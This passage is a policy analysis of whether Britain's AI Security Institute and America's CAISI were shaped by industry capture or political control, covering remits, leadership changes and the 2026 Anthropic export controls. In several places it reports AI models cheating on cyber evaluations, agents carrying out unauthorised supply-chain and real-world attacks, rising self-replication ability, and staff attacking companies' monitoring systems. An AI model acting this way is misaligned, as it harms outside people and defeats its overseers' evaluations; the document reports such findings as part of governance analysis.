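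Agreement among experts is weaker support for the third explanation than it appears, because its value depends on whether they reached it separately. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) came out of an international meeting that May. Participants updated the previous year's priorities to reflect the spread of autonomous agents and the growth of misuse, so the British and American institutes are not alone in their concerns.

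Suppose that a claim is as likely to be true as false, and that each of three groups judges such claims correctly 70 percent of the time. If the groups judge the claim independently and all accept it, the probability that it is true rises to 0.343 ÷ (0.343 + 0.027), or about 93 percent. If two of them copied the first, the probability is still 70 percent. For researchers who read one another's papers and meet at the same conferences, the figure is probably between the two.

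### Findings that embarrass developers

Companies do not appear to choose the AI Security Institute's (AISI's) research, because *Updates on AISI's work* includes some results they would hardly have chosen. In July 2026 AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber evaluations. In September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack tampers with software or services that other people rely on. AISI has also tested whether models would sabotage safety research, and its staff have attacked the systems that companies use to monitor their own models.

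A critic could reply that frightening results make a model look powerful. This is plausible when AISI finds that a model is good at hacking, as in its April report on Mythos Preview. It is less plausible when a model attacks people without permission, because a bank that might pay for a model that is good at hacking would not want one that chooses its own targets.

AISI's research on human influence bears more directly on how companies make money. Its staff study whether people form one-sided emotional bonds with chatbots, and whether a chatbot could steer users for commercial ends without their noticing. A company that wants people to spend more time with its chatbot has little reason to welcome either line of research.

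These examples are strong evidence against the idea that developers dictate AISI's agenda. They fit the other two explanations about equally well, since safety researchers were worried about deceptive AI long before AISI found any evidence of deception.

### Bias, jobs and market power

Critics have a better case about what AISI leaves out. After the government removed bias from AISI's remit in 2025, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. His institute also wanted the government to understand AI's effects on inequality, jobs and the environment, according to Say.

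Some of these harms are already happening, whereas the worst dangers that AISI studies are mostly forecasts. A biased hiring tool could reject thousands of applicants, none of whom would learn why. Such harms also result from companies' everyday decisions, such as which data to use and which customers to serve. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact made this point in UKTN's *AI Safety Institute rebrand is a downgrade of ethics standards* (2025), warning that a government that ignores training data risks leaving "critical decisions to the most powerful internet platforms".

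The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, criticized AISI's approach to security. Khlaaf (2025), in *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, warned that superficial scrutiny could give military systems a "clean chit" before they were ready. She argued that their flaws were not easy to patch and that evaluation had to be "insulated from industry partnerships". If she is right, an institute that helps a developer fix one flaw after another may never consider whether the armed forces should use the model at all.

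Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, sorted the risks in existing lists into seven domains, which provide a rough measure of AISI's coverage:

| Domain | AISI's published work |
|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | Central |
| System safety, failures and limitations | Central |
| Privacy and security | Much on security, little on privacy |
| Misinformation | Some, including studies of persuasion and voters |
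| Human-computer interaction | Some, including emotional attachment and overreliance |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | A little on work and productivity |
| Discrimination and toxicity | Little, and bias is outside its remit |

AISI posted about 40 updates on its blog between January and late October 2026. Judging by their titles and summaries, about a dozen concerned cyber attacks or defences, one measured AI's effect on workers' productivity, and none was mainly about bias or market power. The blog shows what AISI chose to publicise, which may not reflect how it spent its money.

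A government spokesperson told UKTN that bias had "never been" a priority for the institute and that regulators would deal with it. The first claim is hard to accept because the government listed "biased outputs and reasoning" and "systemic discrimination" under the heading "Evaluation priorities" in the founding paper. In February 2024 the AI Safety Institute announced that Chris Summerfield, an Oxford professor of cognitive neuroscience, was joining to lead its work on societal impacts.

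The second claim is stronger, because a small body has to specialise. Slattery and colleagues divide their seven domains into 24 subdomains. If AISI spread 100 technical staff evenly across them, each subdomain would get about four people, too few to build a serious test for biological weapons. Such a test also requires secret knowledge that only a government can safely use, whereas university researchers can study hiring tools and existing regulators can enforce discrimination law. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* introduction describes a similar division of work. The 2023 summit concentrated on misuse and loss of control, and left bias and mass automation to existing international forums.

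This reply holds only if someone else does the neglected work. A regulator may see a hiring tool after an employer has bought it, but will not have early access to the underlying model. AISI could help with little extra work by running other regulators' tests on models it already has. For example, it could give a model 1,000 pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name and count how often the model ranks one name above the other.

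The neglected harms also help to distinguish between the three explanations. Sunak remembered company executives raising the subject of jobs in 2023, so if they had set AISI's agenda, we would expect it to have studied jobs early. Instead, AISI listed threats from labour-market changes under an activity that was new in 2025, and published its pilot study of productivity in February 2026. The delay fits a research community that had thought more about weapons and rogue AI than about jobs. Large developers do have an obvious interest in keeping market power off the agenda. But AISI's silence about it is weak evidence of company influence, because Britain has a competition regulator with legal powers and AISI has none.

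### Whether to build a model at all

AISI mostly asks how dangerous a model is and how to make it safer, and rarely asks in public whether a company should build it. The government decided at the start that AISI would have no responsibility for release decisions, and hoped that its work would "pave the way for increased adoption" of AI. AISI has come closest to the question of whether to build a model in its work on capability thresholds, levels of ability that might justify stricter regulation. Its directors also touched on the question in November 2026, when they complained that developers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable.

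Parts of the safety community often talk about stopping AI development. ControlAI wants to ban superintelligence, and Bilal Chughtai called on companies to slow down when he left Google DeepMind. Beliefs shared with that community therefore don't explain this reticence. Company influence would explain it better, but so would the ordinary rule that civil servants leave such choices to ministers, who in this case wanted economic growth.

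Whoever is responsible, people outside government and the companies have little say. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compared six ways of governing AI, including AISI's. Problems with justifying decisions publicly and letting affected people challenge them were more consistent across the six cases than problems with correcting AI systems or withstanding shocks. Rost made all the ratings himself and offers his results as hypotheses. Still, a translator who expects a new model to take her job has no obvious way to make AISI consider whether the model is worth building.

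### What the incidents of 2026 changed

In its December 2025 trends report, the AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote that models' success rate on its self-replication tests had risen from 5 percent to 60 percent since 2023. The institute had seen no evidence that models tried to copy themselves spontaneously. Evidence of actual misbehaviour therefore cannot explain why AISI adopted the fear of losing control in 2023, when the government founded it. At that time, the fear rested mostly on argument and on forecasts of what models would be able to do.

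Such evidence emerged in 2026. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and during a routine cyber evaluation at AISI, agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI later investigated why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack.

These incidents make it much harder to believe that developers invented the danger to flatter their products or win favourable rules, though developers may still benefit from warning about a real danger. The incidents support the claim that AI agents can escape control, but they do not show that this risk matters more than unemployment or discrimination, or that developers are the right people to manage it.

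They also count against two of the four beliefs. The attack on Hugging Face came from OpenAI's own agents, not from a criminal misusing a finished product, so a test just before release would have come too late. In AISI's case, the test itself put outsiders at risk. Talk of "loss of control" can also draw attention to the model's behaviour and away from the managers responsible for it. If a chemical company's equipment had damaged a neighbour's property, investigators would ask who set it up, who was supervising it and who should pay. AISI did examine its own part, and in October it described changes to its test security and the work that remained.

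### Wider advice and funding for dissent

The AI Security Institute's *About* page says its advisory board consists of "national security and machine learning leaders such as Yoshua Bengio". Such people are well qualified to find a mistake in a test, but less likely to notice if the institute has overlooked a whole subject. In 2023 the government suggested an international, multidisciplinary panel to help assess risks, and a way for the public to report harms.

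AISI could add a trade unionist, a discrimination lawyer and a hospital safety inspector to its board. They would change little if they met four times a year and saw only what staff chose to show them. The board would have more influence if it could order one study a year on a subject outside AISI's usual work and AISI had to publish the results. A £1 million study would take about 1.5 percent of AISI's annual budget. Board members might use this power to promote their own organisations' causes, so they should have to explain their choice publicly.

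AISI already funds some work that could challenge its beliefs. In 2024 it funded the research group Epoch AI to study AI researchers' conflicting predictions about how soon AI will automate their work. It has also interviewed experts about what might prevent AI from doing most intellectual work, and one of its teams checks the methods behind AISI's claims. This work could correct a mistaken forecast or a badly designed test, but it would do little to address the objection that AISI should stop treating companies as partners.

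A tenth of AISI's £15 million for grants would pay for seven projects at £200,000 each, the most it offered individual applicants in a 2024 funding round. Another public body should choose the projects, because AISI's staff would naturally prefer criticism they could use. Some grants would fund poor arguments, and researchers hoping for a second grant might soften their conclusions, just as AISI might soften its own for a developer. Grants lasting several years would reduce that temptation.

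## Control by political leaders as distinct from capture by industry

Political control is the direction of a public body by elected leaders and their appointees, whether or not industry benefits. Even if an institute hired nobody from OpenAI and filled its advisory board with critics of the AI companies, a minister could still decide what it publishes. Much of this control is legitimate. Voters can replace a president but not a civil servant who tests chatbots, so the president may reasonably tell her to test for cyber attacks first, though he has a much weaker claim to decide what her tests found.

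From outside, political control can look like capture, because in both cases experts reach one conclusion and the public hears a milder one or none. But the remedies differ, since banning evaluators from taking jobs at OpenAI would not stop a White House official from suppressing their reports.

### Three questions

We can distinguish political control from capture by asking who gave the instruction, who benefits, and whether the companies could have refused. In a hypothetical case, CAISI's testers find that a model could help attack a power grid, but the final report omits the finding.

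| What happened | Who gave the instruction? | Who benefits? | Could the developer have refused? | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer threatened to stop lending models | The developer | The developer | Yes, and it used that power | Capture |
| A White House official kept the finding secret to protect the grid | An appointee | The public, and incidentally the developer | No | Political control |
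| A White House official cut the finding after the developer's chief executive telephoned | An appointee, at the developer's request | The developer | It had asked for the cut | Capture by way of political control |
| An evaluator trusted her former colleagues' reassurances | Nobody | The developer | The question did not arise | Cultural influence |

The developer gains in all four cases, so knowing who benefits is not enough to distinguish political control from capture. It is more informative to ask whether the developer could have refused, because a captured body seldom forces its industry to do anything expensive. Political control and capture can also occur together, as in the case of the telephone call. A developer may find it easier to persuade one presidential aide than 30 testers, but a critic alleging this would need evidence of the call.

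### The removal of Collin Burns

In April 2026, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to lead CAISI. He lasted four days, according to Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year*. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, cited a Washington Post report that the White House removed him after realising that he had worked for Anthropic. The Commerce Department told Mitchell only that it had moved in a different direction and selected Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term.

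The department did not explain why it changed its mind, so its account does not contradict the Post's. The Post's explanation also fits the administration's conflict with Anthropic at the time. Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a "supply chain risk". In February Trump tried to stop every federal agency from using Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Chief of Staff Meets with Anthropic CEO* recounts.

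However, the White House was not uniformly hostile to Anthropic. Its chief of staff, Susie Wiles, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that April, and the White House called the meeting productive. The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects government networks, was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The Commerce Department may have wanted Burns for his expertise, while someone in the White House objected to his former employer.

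The administration did not object to industry experience in general. In November Trump nominated Michael LoSapio, the security chief of the data analytics firm Palantir, to run the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. LoSapio appears never to have worked in government, according to TechCentral.ie's *Palantir CISO chosen to lead US cyber security effort*. If the Post was right, the administration objected to Burns because of the particular company he had worked for.

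Burns seems to have lost the job because of his ties to Anthropic, whereas critics of the revolving door usually worry that ties to a developer will give an official too much influence. A CAISI employee who hopes for promotion now has a reason to avoid seeming friendly to Anthropic, and might therefore judge its models too harshly.

### Why CAISI stopped publishing

On 2 June Trump signed an executive order on AI and security. It put the Treasury Secretary and the heads of the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in charge of a classified process for measuring models' ability to carry out cyber attacks. The NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers, according to the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026). The order also asked companies to submit advanced models voluntarily, up to 30 days before giving them to other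 partners.

About a week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they put the order into effect. The White House had also told CAISI to remove its May announcement of new testing agreements, according to the story, which Hindustan Times carried under the title *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

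Security concerns may explain part of this, since a report that ranks models by how well they break into networks could help a criminal choose one. They are a weaker reason for removing an announcement that mainly named CAISI's new partners. Some officials thought that Cairncross and his allies simply wanted more say over testing, and others complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI already did.

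The instruction came from political appointees, and developers do not appear to have asked for the silence. At least one leading developer, OpenAI, had talked to officials about preserving CAISI's power and publicly called for it to have more resources. OpenAI's reasons may have been selfish. Analysts told the Journal that companies might have to change their release plans if national security officials could slow them down, so OpenAI may have preferred testers it already knew.

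Before the August questions from Congress, Ted Budd, a senator from the president's Republican Party, wrote to the White House on 26 June asking it to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that published findings help other researchers and praised CAISI for exposing security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

Budd's example suggests how political control could help American developers without any lobbying. Suppose CAISI finds serious flaws in six of ten American models and six of ten Chinese ones. If officials release all ten Chinese reports but only the four clean American ones, readers will see flaws in 60 percent of the Chinese models and none of the American ones, even though every report is accurate. Nobody has shown that officials did this. But CAISI's published work included assessments of the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2,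 according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*, so a fair test of the policy would compare what CAISI is allowed to publish about each country's models.

### The June restrictions on Anthropic

The clearest evidence that the American government can act against a leading developer comes from the same month. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was worried that users could jailbreak Anthropic's newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and on 11 June he called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The next day, at Trump's direction, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called Amodei and told him to expect a letter imposing export controls.

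According to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived*, Amodei called back that night after realising that the ban on access by foreign nationals would force Anthropic to take the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

The administration and Anthropic disagreed about who was to blame. An administration official said Anthropic had known about the weakness and released the models anyway. Anthropic said the government had explicitly approved Fable's release, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). The White House also complained that the company had given Mythos to a foreign organisation with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. A source close to Anthropic said the customer was a global telecoms company, and that Anthropic had withdrawn the customer's access without any threat of export controls.

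Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to show that it had dealt with the jailbreak. An American official said that CAISI and the NSA found the changes inadequate and that Anthropic made more. The heads of several agencies then gradually approved them, and Anthropic released the models again on 1 July.

Anthropic could not have refused. CAISI cannot itself take a model off the market, but its technical judgement helped keep Anthropic's models offline for nearly three weeks because Lutnick could back it with export controls. A government captured by Anthropic would probably not have done this. AISI would have had no comparable way to insist on better safeguards.

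However, the episode does not show that CAISI was independent, because its judgement agreed with what its superiors wanted. We would learn more from a case in which CAISI found a company's fixes adequate while the Commerce Secretary wanted the company's models kept offline. There are also signs that the dispute was about more than danger. Cybersecurity experts later told the administration that other leading models had the same weakness. One source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that, if nobody could make the models impossible to jailbreak, the solution might be a better attitude from Anthropic. Safety testing cannot measure a company's attitude, and if attitude influenced decisions, a developer that lobbied well would have an advantage over one that built safer models.

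### Chris Fall and the move toward the White House

Fall held technical meetings during the dispute but resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that his appointment had always been temporary. The department's April statement had called him the next director and, as Mitchell quoted it, did not say the appointment was temporary. The administration gave no other reason for his resignation, so the resignation is evidence of instability but not of pressure from industry or the White House.

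In July the department expected to announce a successor within weeks, but in early November Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, was still acting director. Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, had led NIST for only three weeks when Fall's resignation became public.

Meanwhile, White House officials became more involved in CAISI's work. Around April, Lutnick had invited Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to help manage CAISI, according to the October report that CNA relayed. Under a later plan, three senior CAISI officials would report to the two men. A White House official blamed the plan on poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Lutnick's invitation suggests that the White House did not simply seize control.

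The two former officials who told the Associated Press about the informal reporting to the White House (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety*, 2026) spoke anonymously to protect current staff from repercussions. Some observers thought the arrangement might bring CAISI more prominence and money, both of which it could use. But informal reporting makes it hard to find out who gave an instruction, because it may leave no letter or minutes for Congress to request.

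It also ties CAISI to officials who may not stay in their jobs. Later in November the administration replaced Cairncross with Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer. A person familiar with the change told the Journal that Trump supported firing Cairncross because he lacked the credentials, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. Cairncross was at least the third official with a say over CAISI's work to leave in about seven months, after Burns and Fall.

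### Capture by part of the industry

The government's hostility to Anthropic could mean that other companies had captured it. Stigler's theory allows one group of firms to use the state against another, and Rilinger found that California's electricity regulator dealt with several opposing interests. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, however, anyone claiming capture would still have to show that the favoured companies helped to bring about the decisions.

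OpenAI might have gained customers who lost Anthropic's models, but it probably did not engineer the restrictions, because they also affected its own product. Its new model, GPT-5.6, was on hold while it talked to officials about the release. According to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*, five Democratic senators later wrote that OpenAI had limited public access to the model after these discussions.

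Amazon fits the case for industry capture better in one respect, because it raised the alarm. But as an investor in Anthropic, it stood to lose money from the shutdown. Jassy may have been worried about the jailbreak, as he said.

The influence of the venture capitalists in the White House does not explain these events any better. David Sacks had warned that overzealous testing could slow the release of models. By June he had stepped back from daily work on AI policy, and his colleague Sriram Krishnan was preparing to leave, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*. As their influence declined, the government moved toward more testing. Axios noted that Lutnick's export controls had in effect created a licensing regime that might eventually apply to other developers. Sacks had mocked a similar system as "a DMV for AI".

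The strongest case concerns Nvidia, which makes the chips that developers use to train their models. Four former Commerce Department officials described to CBS News the department's failure to act against chip smuggling into China (*Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*). For a year, the department added no companies to the list of those that American firms may not supply. One former employee said enforcement officers had found suspicious activity at Southeast Asian sites that received Nvidia's chips, and that the department's directors did nothing about it.

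Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was close to Trump and advised him on AI policy. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Huang resigned during a scandal in November, Trump lobbied the company's board, which reinstated Huang 11 days later.

A regulator that stops enforcing a rule against a well-connected company is a much better candidate for corrosive capture than CAISI. But these accounts do not show that Nvidia asked the department to hold back, and officials may have wanted to avoid a quarrel with China during trade talks. The allegations also concern export enforcement, not AI testing. Lutnick oversees both, so his department may have been too lenient with a chip maker in the same year it was severe with a developer.

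### Whether the government has muted findings for industry

Critics who spoke to the Associated Press worried that the White House might alter or mute CAISI's findings in deference to the technology industry. CAISI's rejection of Anthropic's first fixes and the tone of the administration's new Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates AI policy, both count against this concern. In October the force told developers to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

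The September accord with AI companies supports the critics more, because none of the steps reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* includes a role for CAISI. On 3 December officials met the six signatories, which include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, to agree on dates. By the end of the year each company would form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor its models' safety. By 31 January 2027 it would aim to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance.

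An auditor hired by OpenAI can probably see more inside the company than CAISI can, but OpenAI can replace the auditor. OpenAI also joined the accord voluntarily, whereas Anthropic had no choice about the export controls in June. Deference to industry is therefore more plausible in the accord than in the decisions about CAISI's reports. The government may have let companies supervise themselves, which would leave it fewer findings to keep quiet about.

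Outsiders cannot settle the matter while CAISI's reports stay secret, because they cannot tell whether a report is being withheld to spare a developer embarrassment or to protect hospitals from hackers. Around early November, the administration also refused to release key documents about its voluntary testing framework, even though it had reached an agreement in September with the campaign group that sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, told the Associated Press that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that called for discretion and secrecy. He thought this overshadowed risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

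Nor could outsiders check the security reasons behind the White House's reported request that American developers withhold models from AISI.

### Protecting CAISI from both kinds of pressure

By November CAISI had an acting director from a university, and the White House had more control over its work than any developer did. This reduced some of the risks of the revolving door but did not make CAISI independent. A director who never worked for Anthropic can still lose his job for a finding that helps Anthropic, and staff who fear their own government may slant their conclusions as readily as staff who fear losing access to models.

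Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, wants Congress to make CAISI a permanent unit of NIST. The five Democratic senators asked for a statutory framework for evaluating models, and their party will control both chambers from January 2027. A law that only made CAISI permanent would keep the office open without protecting its findings. Congress could also give the director a fixed term and require a written reason for dismissal, but a court might decide that this interferes with the president's powers. A fixed term also wouldn't help if the president left the post empty.

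A publication rule might work better. It could require CAISI to publish a summary of each evaluation within 90 days unless a named official signed a statement that secrecy was necessary. Congressional committees could read the full report and a record of every request to change it, whether from a company or the White House. Officials could still abuse the secrecy exception, but they would have to sign their names, and committee members from both parties could compare CAISI's findings with what the public had been told.

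## Whether capture eased the turn toward security and competitiveness

Both institutes had dropped the word "safety" from their names before the White House became closely involved in CAISI's work in 2026. Politicians announced both changes, but politicians can redirect a public body more easily if its staff are willing. The institutes had hired from developers, relied on them for models and shared many of their beliefs about risk. Capture could therefore have eased the change even if no company asked for it.

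### The argument and the evidence it needs

The claim rests on four premises:

1. Before 2025, the institutes were close to the developers.
2. The new missions suited the developers better than the old ones.
3. Because of this closeness, staff were willing to accept the new missions, or the institutes were too dependent to resist them.
4. Resistance from staff could have delayed or limited the change.
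5. Therefore, without the closeness, the change would have been slower or smaller.

The evidence for the first premise is good, at least for senior technical staff and access to models. To support the second, a critic would have to compare the old and new missions and show that developers benefited from the change.

The third premise needs evidence from inside the institutes, such as emails or interviews in which former developer employees welcome a change that their colleagues oppose. Silence alone would not show that they welcomed it, because people also keep quiet when they are afraid or when their work has hardly changed. The fourth premise is easy to overlook. In 2024, NIST employees reportedly threatened to resign over Paul Christiano's appointment, but he still got the job.

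Even if all four premises are true, Carpenter and Moss would call the result capture only if developers had intended it; otherwise they would call it cultural influence.

Closeness to industry matters less if the government would probably have redirected the institute anyway. Suppose a new president would redirect 90 of 100 institutes with no ties to industry, and 95 of 100 with close ties. Closeness would then have made the difference for only 5 of the 95 redirected institutes, or about 5 percent. Under a government that had not changed, the figures might be 20 and 40, and closeness would have made the difference for half of the 40. These numbers are invented, but they show why the claim that capture eased the turn is more promising for Britain, where the government had not changed, than for the United States.

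### Britain puts bias and free speech outside the remit

By February 2025, Britain's Labour government had been in office for seven months. In January it had launched its AI Opportunities Action Plan, which aimed to make the country a centre of AI innovation. Britain and the United States then declined to sign a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI at a summit in Paris. Days later, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute, as Computer Weekly reported in *Government renames AI Safety Institute and teams up with Anthropic*.

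The UK government's press release of 14 February, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, listed chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse among the institute's concerns. The new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, and the institute would assess risks with the defence ministry's scientists. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

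The same press release announced an agreement with Anthropic. The government's Sovereign AI unit, which is separate from AISI, would explore with the company how its Claude chatbot could improve public services and help scientists. In *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, Meyer (2025) reports that the government disclosed no financial terms and said it would seek similar agreements with other companies. The government also planned to use Anthropic's data on how people use Claude to help it decide how to prepare workers for AI.

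The timing is weak evidence that Anthropic had any say in AISI's remit, even though it looks bad, because a government with two AI announcements and one big speech will naturally put them together. To show a connection, we would need evidence that Anthropic raised the institute's work on bias during the negotiations. The agreement does show that ministers wanted something from the developers besides access for testing, which gave ministers their own reason to keep the companies happy.

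Kyle said in a press release that the institute's work "won't change", although the same release narrowed its focus. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah's select committee that other programmes in his department dealt with bias, and that he had "instructed" the institute to take a leading role in testing open and closed models from any country. In *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament the same day, Kyle (2025) maintained that the new name reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on".

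This was partly true. Security had been a main concern from the start, but the institute had also examined whether AI could manipulate public opinion or reinforce biases in transport and emergency services. Meyer noted that it had invited grant applications on these subjects. He also thought the institute no longer seemed interested in AI escaping human control. Kyle's letter contradicted this, warning that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. The institute's first grant fund under its new name paid for research on how to oversee and control highly capable systems. But the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* justified the fund by its benefits for public trust, adoption and growth.

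### The American institute becomes a centre for standards and innovation

The American change came less than four months after the British one, under a new president. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The institute had always had little power to limit them, because companies took part in its tests voluntarily.

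Lutnick's predecessor, Gina Raimondo, had also linked the institute to innovation. When she published its strategy in May 2024, the Department of Commerce listed two principles, that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science. Raimondo presented innovation as a benefit of safety, saying "Safety fosters innovation," and added that societies that uphold human rights should write the rules for AI. Lutnick instead made innovation part of the institute's name and gave staff specific tasks to promote it.

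Some of the tasks the U.S. Department of Commerce assigned to CAISI continued the old work. CAISI would make voluntary agreements with developers and test models for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also look for hidden weaknesses in the AI systems of America's adversaries. Other tasks were more openly commercial. CAISI would assess the state of international AI competition, oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, and help ensure American dominance of international AI standards.

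The change affected agreements with developers as well as the name. According to NIST, the May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI built on earlier partnerships, which CAISI had renegotiated to reflect Lutnick's instructions and the president's AI Action Plan. That month NIST also removed "safety" from the name of a consortium of about 280 organisations that advises it on measuring AI. But the administration did not drop safety topics entirely. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported that one of the consortium's six new working groups covers bias and the limitations of generative tools.

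Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025) saw a turn from long-term risk and public accountability toward innovation, speed and global competitiveness. MacKenzie, writing for the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, saw the institute's core mission continuing under a new name (*Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). A year later, two sources told the AI news site Transformer that CAISI was still testing frontier models as it had under Biden (*Making CAISI the AI agency we need*). Both views can be right, because Lutnick added commercial tasks without ending the tests.

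### Security aims and competitiveness aims

The two institutes' missions changed in different ways:

| Institute | Security and safety aims | Competitiveness aims | Social aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, before | Weapons, cyber attacks, loss of control | Wider adoption of AI, as a hoped-for result | Bias and misinformation |
| Britain, after | The same, with more on fraud and child sexual abuse | Adoption and economic growth, as a reason for the work | Bias explicitly excluded |
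| United States, before | The science of AI safety | Innovation, as a result of safety | Human rights and trust, in Raimondo's statement |
| United States, after | Cyber attacks, biological and chemical weapons, flaws in foreign systems | Assessing competitors, opposing foreign rules, leading on standards | None among the listed tasks |

Britain treated economic growth mainly as a reason to test models, and AISI's staff could go on looking for dangerous flaws without having to promote anyone's products. In the United States, promoting American companies became part of CAISI's job. The same employee might test whether an OpenAI model could help someone make biological weapons and also prepare arguments against a foreign law that OpenAI dislikes.

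A security mission can lead to stricter rules, so it does not necessarily suit developers. In October 2026 AI minister Kanishka Narayan promised to amend Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to address the risk of losing control of AI systems, including through reporting serious incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*.

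Developers gain more clearly when governments neglect everyday harms. Commenting on OpenAI's 2026 proposals for federal law in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) noted that the company confined "safety" to catastrophic risks such as weapons and loss of control. This definition left out privacy, discrimination, fraud and lost jobs, which are behind most AI regulation and create continuing costs for companies. Khan found the narrow definition defensible but convenient for developers.

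The second premise of the argument is therefore partly true. Developers probably benefited when the institutes dropped bias as a topic and when CAISI began to oppose foreign regulation. It is less clear that they benefited from more tests for cyber attacks.

### Politics, law, fear and Washington

The simplest alternative explanation is a change of political leaders. If this was the cause, the new mission should have appeared soon after the new leaders arrived, and similar changes should have appeared in parts of government where developers have little influence. The American case fits this explanation well. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI within days of taking office, and Lutnick said he was acting under the president's direction.

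The institute's third name also supports this explanation. CAISI became CAISSI after Trump told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that the order changed no statute and imposed no duties on companies. The order applies across the executive branch, including to agencies that have never hired anyone from OpenAI.

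The change of leadership explains less of the turn in Britain. Labour had inherited an institute created by a Conservative prime minister, so Kyle may have needed seven months to reshape it. But when Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, he moved the institute to the Cabinet Office but kept its name. That November, the AI Security Institute still described its mission as giving governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI".

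Neither institute had a founding statute, which may have made the changes easier. If so, we would expect that ministers acted without asking legislators, and that changing a similar body with duties fixed in law required new legislation. The first prediction is correct. Kyle announced his change in a speech and informed Parliament afterwards, and Lutnick announced his in a press statement.

But a statute protects only the duties that legislators put into it. Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) describes a draft American bill of June 2026 that would give CAISI a legal basis but let the commerce secretary appoint its director and require it to monitor foreign competitors. Congress could therefore make the competitiveness mission permanent. Transformer reported that some lawmakers have considered moving CAISI to another department because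 the Commerce Department's main purpose, economic growth, can conflict with safety.

The lack of a statute, rather than capture, could explain why the missions were so easy to change. If nothing prevented Lutnick from rewriting CAISI's tasks, he did not need its staff to agree with him. The lack of a statute does not explain why the missions moved toward security or competitiveness.

Fear of dismissal could also have kept staff quiet. If so, we would expect them to object in private, and those easiest to dismiss to comply most readily, whichever company they had worked for before. The American institute was little more than a year old when Trump returned to office, so most of its employees were new, and new federal employees are easier to dismiss than established ones. The administration was also cutting the federal workforce. Fear is therefore a plausible explanation in the United States,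 although the clearest signs of it at CAISI come from 2026, after the removal of Collin Burns. It is a poor explanation in Britain, because there is no sign of a similar threat at AISI.

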